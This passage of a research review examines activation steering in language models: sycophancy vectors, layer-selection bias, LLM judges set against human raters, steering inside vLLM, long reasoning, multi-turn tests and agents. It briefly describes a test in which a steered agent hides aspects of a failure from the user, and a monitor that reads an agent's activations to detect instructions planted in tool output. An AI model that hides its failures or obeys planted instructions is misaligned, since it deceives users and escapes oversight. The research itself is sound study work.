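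In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sycophancy vector has to come from sycophancy data. They took ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge from a public library of personas and compared them with a CAA vector made from about 2,000 pairs. They ran the comparison on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, using 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion. They asked each question with the answers in both orders, because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time.

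Vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) reduced sycophancy on average 68% as much as CAA did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. They were almost at right angles to the CAA vector, with similarities below 0.17. Taken alone, the Qwen result suggests that an off-the-shelf persona vector reduces sycophancy about as well as one made for the purpose.

The random vectors make this less impressive. In Gemma, ten random vectors at the same coefficient barely changed sycophancy. In Qwen they reduced it by 0.76 on average, between a third and almost half of the roughly 1.7 to 2.3 reduction from the critical roles. CAA has the same problem in Qwen. One plausible reason is that unsteered Qwen agreed with the user 84% of the time, and almost any disturbance will weaken a tendency that strong.

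Role names were also an unreliable guide to a vector's effect on sycophancy. Steering towards agreeable roles did not reliably increase it. The Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced it in both models, but the researchers had to add them in Gemma and subtract them in Qwen. Kelkar and colleagues did not test the sycophancy vector of Chen's team, so their results compare CAA only with general role vectors, not with persona vectors made for the trait.

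### Layers and coefficients chosen after the fact

A layer sweep tends to exaggerate a vector's effect when researchers use the same questions to choose the layer and to calculate the final score. Each layer's score is partly luck, and choosing the highest favours layers that got lucky. If a vector has no effect at any of 32 layers and each score has a standard error of 0.05, the best layer will appear to have an effect of about 0.10. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real exaggeration is smaller. It couldn't explain the largest changes in the Llama 2 experiments, but it could easily produce an apparent effect of a few points.

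Choosing the layer on separate questions avoids this problem and requires only more data. Tan's, Wu's and Kelkar's teams all tuned and tested on different questions. Kelkar's team repeated the split with several random seeds, and 12% to 15% of the test questions in each split were also used to choose the coefficient in another split. Yang's team chose one strength per method using the full set of test questions and acknowledges that this may inflate the scores somewhat.

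Tuning can also favour one method over another, because a coefficient that works for one method's vector may be far too weak or too strong for another's. Even the same role vectors needed a coefficient of 2,000 in Gemma and 200 in Qwen, because Qwen's activations are smaller.

*AutoLexSteer*, by Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), is a careful study that still has this weakness. They made vectors that push a model from one word towards a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". They were worried that contrast pairs usually differ in length, wording and format as well as in the concept, so they built theirs from matched lists of clues. For this pair, both lists contain "money" and "finance", but one adds "teller" and the other "bonds". They started with 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words and kept about 130 after filtering out those that gave the answer away or differed in length.

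Wang's team chose the layer and coefficient on separate data. Their vectors scored 1.28 out of 2 where the target word fitted the sentence and 0.18 where it was irrelevant. A baseline, the difference between the two words' embeddings, scored 0.43, but it might have done better with its own settings, because the team applied it at the layer and coefficient chosen for their own vectors.

### What the judges reward

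LLM judges made it cheap to score thousands of answers, but the scores depend heavily on what the judges are asked. In AxBench, raising the steering strength always made answers less relevant to the instruction, while in the later layers it kept adding more of the concept to them. Scoring only for the concept would therefore favor a strength at which the model no longer answers the question, and an answer full of topic words can score higher than a coherent one.

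Asking the judge about relevance and fluency as well fixes only part of the problem, because the judge's ratings may still be wrong. Luo and colleagues had three people rate free-form answers from two steered models, then compared their ratings with those of an automatic judge. Before seeing the results, the team had set a minimum score of 0.80 for the judge's agreement with the human raters. The judge scored 0.56, so they didn't use its ratings as evidence.

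The human ratings also changed which model the vector appeared to improve. When the team scored the fixed answer options, only Qwen corrected users who were wrong without opposing users who were right. In the freely written answers, the vector raised DeepSeek's rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, and Qwen's by less than two, which could be chance.

Researchers can check a judge on a small budget by comparing it with human labelers. Wang and colleagues had people label 200 answers and found an agreement of 0.87 between the people and the judge.

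### The case for steering after the re-tests

Benchmarks that rank steering against prompting treat them as alternatives, although a researcher can use both. In Tan and colleagues' tests with changed prompts, many vectors still moved the model's answers when the user's message had already told it how to behave, much as the original sycophancy vector had worked alongside few-shot prompts. It remains unclear how much the combination reduces relevance and fluency compared with a stronger prompt alone.

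The gap to prompting has also narrowed. AxBench's own trained vector, ReFT-r1, scored 0.633 at one layer of the 2B model, against 0.698 for the prompt, and A-PSR later overtook the prompt on the same kind of score. But both methods train their vectors with backward passes, so their success doesn't strengthen the case for the simple subtraction that made steering easy. Yang and colleagues also found that A-PSR and ReFT-r1 needed more examples to approach their full effect, while the difference in means kept a large share of its smaller effect with only a few.

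Another defence is that steering was always meant for testing as well as control. Adding a direction to the activations can show whether that direction influences the answer, which a prompt can't do. Luo's vector raised the preference for the accurate answer by 4.2 logits, and its exact opposite lowered it by 3.9, which is hard to explain as general damage to the model. This use suits the difference in means, which AxBench found to be an excellent detector, because steering can test whether a direction that detects a concept also affects what the model writes.

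When a researcher wants to say what a direction represents, the missing controls matter more, and it doesn't matter that a prompt would have controlled the model better. A vector that beats random directions does affect the answer, but it may represent opposition to the user instead of honesty.

### Did cheap tools produce weak papers?

No published count seems to show whether easy-to-use tools led to many weak papers, as these results might suggest. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' review of 184 interpretability papers comes closest, but it looked at how capable the studied models were, not at the controls. A proper count would sample steering papers and record how many included a random vector and a serious prompt for comparison, separate data for choosing the layer, and a judge checked against people. It would also need to compare the share of weak papers before and after the tools appeared,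 because their number would rise as the field grew even if the share stayed the same.

The re-tests document faults in a design but don't show how many papers have them. Wu and colleagues cite earlier criticism that existing benchmarks covered few methods on a toy scale. Yang and colleagues list what five benchmarks left out. AxBench, for example, measured only relevance and fluency as side effects. Both reviews concern benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about the average paper.

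There is some evidence that the packages are not to blame. Tan's team names four papers that had not studied how steering varies between inputs, including Turner et al., Zou et al. and Rimsky et al. All four helped establish the method and date from 2023, before repeng made steering an installable package. Later users may have copied the omission along with the method.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* overstates a result in its workshop abstract, which claims that role vectors, unlike CAA, keep the model accurate when the user is right. In the full paper, the model responded correctly to all 16 factual claims whether it was steered with the Skeptic vector, the Judge vector or CAA. This single abstract doesn't show how common such overstatement is.

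Low costs also helped the people who found the faults. Tan's team needed only one type of GPU for 40 datasets, and Braun did his study for a master's degree. Luo's team published scripts that recalculate their similarity tables from stored activations in under a minute, without a GPU or the model's weights.

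## Designs that are still hard in 2026

A sweep over 32 layers with five coefficients and 100 multiple-choice questions needs 16,000 forward passes. If the model writes its answers instead, it picks tokens partly at random, so a researcher runs each combination with three random seeds and gets 48,000 answers. The table compares three kinds of output and gives times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB card.

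| | Answer letter | Short answer | Long transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated per run | none, one forward pass | 100 | 20,000 |
| Runs | 16,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Tokens generated in total | none | 4.8 million | 960 million |
| Time with repeng | minutes | 2.1 hours | 35 days |
| Time with EasySteer | minutes | 9 minutes | 38 hours |
| Judge calls | none | 48,000 | 48,000, with 20,000 tokens to read in each |

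The generation times are the token counts divided by speeds from *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a steering tool. They are too low for transcripts, because those speeds are for answers of at most 2,048 tokens, and longer texts need more key-value cache. With Llama-3.1-8B, a 20,000-token transcript takes 2.6 GB of cache, so a 24 GB card has room for at most three beside the weights.

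Few researchers would run the whole sweep on transcripts. If they first choose the layer using shorter output, three coefficients, 100 questions and three seeds give 900 transcripts, or 18 million tokens, which take 16 hours to generate at repeng's speed and 42 minutes at EasySteer's. But that layer may not be the best one for transcripts, since multiple-choice sweeps had already proved a poor guide to written answers.

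Judging adds to the compute needed. *Genesis Steering* (2026) used Gemma 2 27B to label 73,600 answers of 256 tokens each. To keep this manageable, the team read off the probability of each answer letter instead of having the judge write a verdict, so every label took one forward pass.

### Why hooks and fast generation conflict

Hugging Face Transformers generates text slowly even without steering. It usually processes answers in fixed batches, so the GPU does less useful work as the shorter answers finish and the longest one continues. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models to many users, can replace a finished answer with a waiting request after any forward pass. It also wastes less memory by storing the key-value cache in small blocks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports 2.8 requests per second for Transformers and 14.1 for vLLM when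 running Llama-2-13B on an A100 with 256-token answers.

Fast engines also spend less time launching work on the GPU. Each forward pass consists of hundreds of small GPU programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one at a time. When the model generates a single token per answer, many kernels finish so quickly that launching them takes a significant share of the time. *Foundry* (2026) describes the usual remedy, the CUDA graph. The engine records all the launches of one forward pass and then replays them with a single command.

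A hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, and a recording contains only GPU operations. If the hook has to make a decision or copy data during the run, the engine must go back to launching kernels individually, which is called eager mode. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of heavy hook use in Transformers in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. Copying seven activations per layer to CPU memory added 34% to 60% overhead with PyTorch hooks and 54% to 71% with nnsight. Steering at one layer copies nothing to the CPU and should add much less. The bigger problem for steering is that code written around such hooks keeps researchers in the slower eager mode.

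### Steering inside vLLM

Steering in vLLM requires tracking which tokens belong to which request, because the engine mixes tokens from different requests in one forward pass. If one request has a 12-token prompt to process while two others are each generating a token, the residual stream has 14 rows. To steer only the last request, the software has to add the steering vector to row 14 alone. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin released through a UK government code repository, looks up where each request's rows begin and applies the vector there, so steered and unsteered requests can share a batch.

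vLLM also keeps the residual stream in two pieces that it adds together later. For plain addition it doesn't matter which piece receives the vector. Clamping and ablation depend on how much of the direction is already present, so they need the sum, which is what the hook in *VERS* (2026) edits.

The engine can record the steering addition in the CUDA graph as a kernel that adds the vector stored at a fixed address in GPU memory. Users then change the steering by overwriting that vector. IBM's plugin, which Ko, Fang and colleagues describe in *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), does this by default and uses ordinary PyTorch hooks only in eager mode. They call the slowdown small but give no measurements.

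Xu and colleagues did measure EasySteer, on an Nvidia A6000 with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They steered all 28 layers with vectors of zeros, which left the length of the answers unchanged. These are tokens per second for answers of up to 2,048 tokens:

| | One request at a time | Many requests |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 68 | 7,563 |
| EasySteer | 57 | 7,074 |
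| pyreft | 28 | 653 |
| repeng | 35 | 317 |

EasySteer was 22 times as fast as repeng with many requests but only 1.6 times as fast with one, so most of the gain comes from vLLM's batching. Someone who chats with a single steered model would notice little difference.

In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) compared EasySteer with their own system. The two were about equally fast with simple steering inside the CUDA graph. More complex steering makes EasySteer split the graph, which reduced throughput by up to 39%. In eager mode, four steering methods reduced throughput by 56% to 82%. Xu's team had reported a loss of 6.5%. Their baseline may also have run in eager mode, since its 68 tokens per second is slow for a card that can read the model's weights more than 200 times a second.

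Blum and colleagues also steered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with the older research libraries. The average wait between tokens was 154% longer than in unsteered vLLM with nnsight and 443% longer with TransformerLens, compared with 1.2% longer with OrigaMI. These figures include everything that makes the libraries slower than vLLM, not just the hook. The gap may be narrowing, because the developers of vLLM-Lens report that a newer nnsight, running on vLLM, matched their speed on one GPU.

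Prompt caching in fast engines can contaminate a control run, a new problem for steering experiments. Many engines keep the key-value cache for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins the same way. A steered run and its unsteered control usually share a beginning, so one could reuse values computed for the other. OrigaMI doesn't yet support different interventions on requests that share a cached beginning.

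### Long chains of reasoning

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, trained to write long chains of thought before it answers. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) steered it on block-stacking puzzles that replace the names of the actions with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up". QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of the renamed ones, on which it wrote 16,000 tokens on average.

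The team suspected that the model gradually works out what the words mean. They averaged its activations at those words late in successful solutions and injected the result early in new attempts. Accuracy rose from 33% to at most 43%. Vectors averaged over several sets of replacement words worked best, which suggests they represent the action more than the word used for it.

Compute is the main obstacle to detecting gains of this size. For the difference between 33% and 43% to be twice its standard error, each setting needs about 190 puzzles, or three million tokens from a model whose weights alone take up some 65 GB. A sweep over 160 settings would need almost half a billion tokens. A faster engine removes part of this obstacle by reducing the GPU time per token.

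Other studies change how a model reasons, an effect researchers can detect with fewer examples. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) covers vectors for habits such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made the habit more frequent and subtracting it made it rarer, in both models tested. But counting backtracking doesn't measure whether the answers improved. Xu and colleagues used steering to stop a model from overthinking and report higher accuracy with 40% fewer tokens, which also reduces the compute the experiment needs.

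Steering at a constant strength can do harm over many steps of reasoning. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a coefficient that starts high and shrinks as the answer goes on. This adds two settings to tune, the rate and shape of the decline, on outputs where each trial takes the most compute.

### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, the model's steered replies stay in the context and influence later ones. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests this with Qwen3-8B over 20 turns, using five concepts and a fixed series of follow-up questions. With CAA, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% at the start to 10% at the end, because the model got stuck repeating itself. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71%, and the paper's own steering method overtook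 it by turn 20. The team had tuned every steering method on the first turn only, so a weaker coefficient might have prevented the repetition with CAA.

*DIAL* (2026) reports a much steeper decline for prompts. The test was a conversation of ten unrelated requests, and the prompt named the concept only in the first. By turn 10, prompting scored 0.25 out of 2 overall, and DIAL, a trained steering method, scored 0.75. The steering vector acted on every token while the instruction appeared only once, so a fairer comparison is with an instruction repeated in every turn, which the team plotted separately.

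These two results for prompts differ so widely partly because one test used a system prompt and related questions while the other used neither. There is no agreed standard for what a multi-turn test should contain. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) counts reused sentences across turns, but that count also rises in unsteered conversations, because each turn adds more text to match. The tests pair a steered model with an unsteered copy that plays the user. In one of them, the steered model is an agent hiding several aspects of a failure, and the user asks about one aspect per turn.

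Agents that call tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, are even harder to steer, and studies of steering them seem to be scarce. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) concerns steering models that work together so that each keeps to its own role. vLLM Hook includes an example that reads an agent's activations before it acts to estimate whether its next step follows an instruction planted in a tool's output, but the example doesn't change the activations.

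Small amounts of damage from steering also add up over an agent's many tool calls. Suppose an unsteered model formats 99.5% of its calls correctly and a steered one 98%. Steering then cuts the chance of getting through 50 calls without a formatting error from 78% to 36%. A researcher who counts only finished tasks might conclude that the vector changed the agent's goals when it had only caused more formatting errors. Fast engines make such runs practical, but a good experiment also needs realistic tasks, tools that behave the same way in every run, and a score that separates the intended change from accidental damage, and no steering library supplies these.

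### Effects that appear late

A steered model can change course partway through an answer, and a short answer may end before that happens. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to push models off topic. Sometimes the model wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of cases, and smaller Llama and Gemma models did it less often. They found 26 features linked to the behaviour, and removing them cut the rate of repeated attempts by 25%.

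At a rate of 3.8%, 100 answers contain about four examples. Measuring the rate with a standard error of half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 answers, each long enough for a restart to occur. The difficulty is again mostly compute, and it is greater because the model that shows the effect most clearly is large.

Steering can have an effect that continues after the steering stops, and compute alone won't explain why. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only at the start is enough for many behaviours. The paper leaves open whether a lasting internal state carries the effect forward or the model simply continues in the style of the text it has already written. One way to test this would be to give the opening written under steering to an unsteered copy of the model. If the copy continues in the same way, the text is enough to sustain the effect. This test requires control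 over which cached values the model reuses, so better software would help.

### A fair contest with fine-tuning

The Llama 2 experiments left the comparison with fine-tuning unsettled. *DIAL* comes closer to a fair test because it includes a LoRA version of the method. At turn 10 of the conversations, that version scored 0.16, and 0.12 after training on longer contexts. But it takes the concept from a line in the prompt, so it can drift from the concept just as a prompted model does. A LoRA trained permanently on one concept would not depend on that line.

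Other evidence favours steering. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) builds on a finding that trained steering vectors can match fully fine-tuned reasoning models, though these are not difference-in-means vectors.

A well-tuned fine-tuning baseline is within an individual's budget. Trying every combination of three learning rates, three adapter sizes and three training lengths takes 27 runs, or nine GPU-hours per behaviour at the 20 GPU-minutes per run of the Llama 2 experiments. The hard part is deciding what to hold equal when comparing fine-tuning with steering. Contrast pairs suit a steering vector, but fine-tuning works better with full answers, so giving both methods the same data handicaps one of them. The methods also have to be compared at either the same strength of effect or the same amount of damage. The ranking may depend on which is chosen, so researchers need an agreed protocol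 more than another library.

### Many model families

Better libraries have helped most with repeating an experiment on other models. Neuronpedia's interp-engine, which runs on vLLM, offers the same 34 named access points in every architecture and has passed comparisons with other tools on more than 50 models (Lin 2026, *Introducing*). Those comparisons also exposed wrong outputs in some of the other tools. OrigaMI still needs someone to place its access points by hand in each new architecture. One lie-detection test was run in vLLM-Lens on five models from five companies, the largest with a trillion parameters, and took less than six minutes on each. However, it used up to 20 H100 cards and read activations without steering.

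Most steering papers still test two or three model families. Even if those families were drawn at random, three successes out of three would be consistent, at the usual 5% level, with a method that fails in up to 63% of all families. Ten out of ten would lower that limit to 26%.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that trained vectors often keep part of their effect in a closely related model, such as a base model and its chat version, but a model from another company still needs its own vectors. Results also vary between models. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) covers steering towards analogies in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and the effect in Llama was weak. The software is largely in place, but working with several models still takes compute and the patience to tune each one as carefully as the first.

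### People instead of judges

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports paying 30 people recruited online £5.40 each to rate 40 texts in a 20-minute session. Six people rated each text, so rating 200 texts cost £162, or 81 pence per text, before fees. At that rate, rating the 48,000 short answers in the sweep would cost almost £39,000. A 20,000-token transcript takes about an hour to read, so having six people read 100 of them would cost nearly £10,000 at the same hourly pay.

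Researchers therefore use people to check the judge on a small sample. In *MetaSteer* (2026), one postgraduate student rated 50 answers, with an agreement of about 0.70. Larger checks show that an overall figure can hide weak spots. In the study with 30 raters, the correlation between people and judge was 0.80 overall but 0.44 for informality, where the raters also agreed least with one another. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, which had 15 raters, the correlation ranged from 0.50 for Llama to 0.81 for Qwen. Its raters confirmed the order of the methods, rating prompted analogies above steered ones.

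A judge model may also overstate what steering achieves. In *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024), steering raised the truthfulness of LLaMA's answers on TruthfulQA from 24.0% to 58.0% according to a fine-tuned GPT judge, but from 23.4% to 47.9% according to ten human experts. For Llama-2-chat, however, the experts' ratings rose slightly more than the judge's, so a fixed adjustment can't correct the judge's error for both models.

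Paying for more raters helps only as far as people agree on what they are rating. Yang and colleagues defend their judge, which AxBench also uses, by citing a check in which five people each scored 30 answers. The judge's scores correlated with the people's at 0.58, about as well as the people's correlated with one another (0.57), but neither figure is high. Clearer rating instructions might raise both and would take little extra computing or software.
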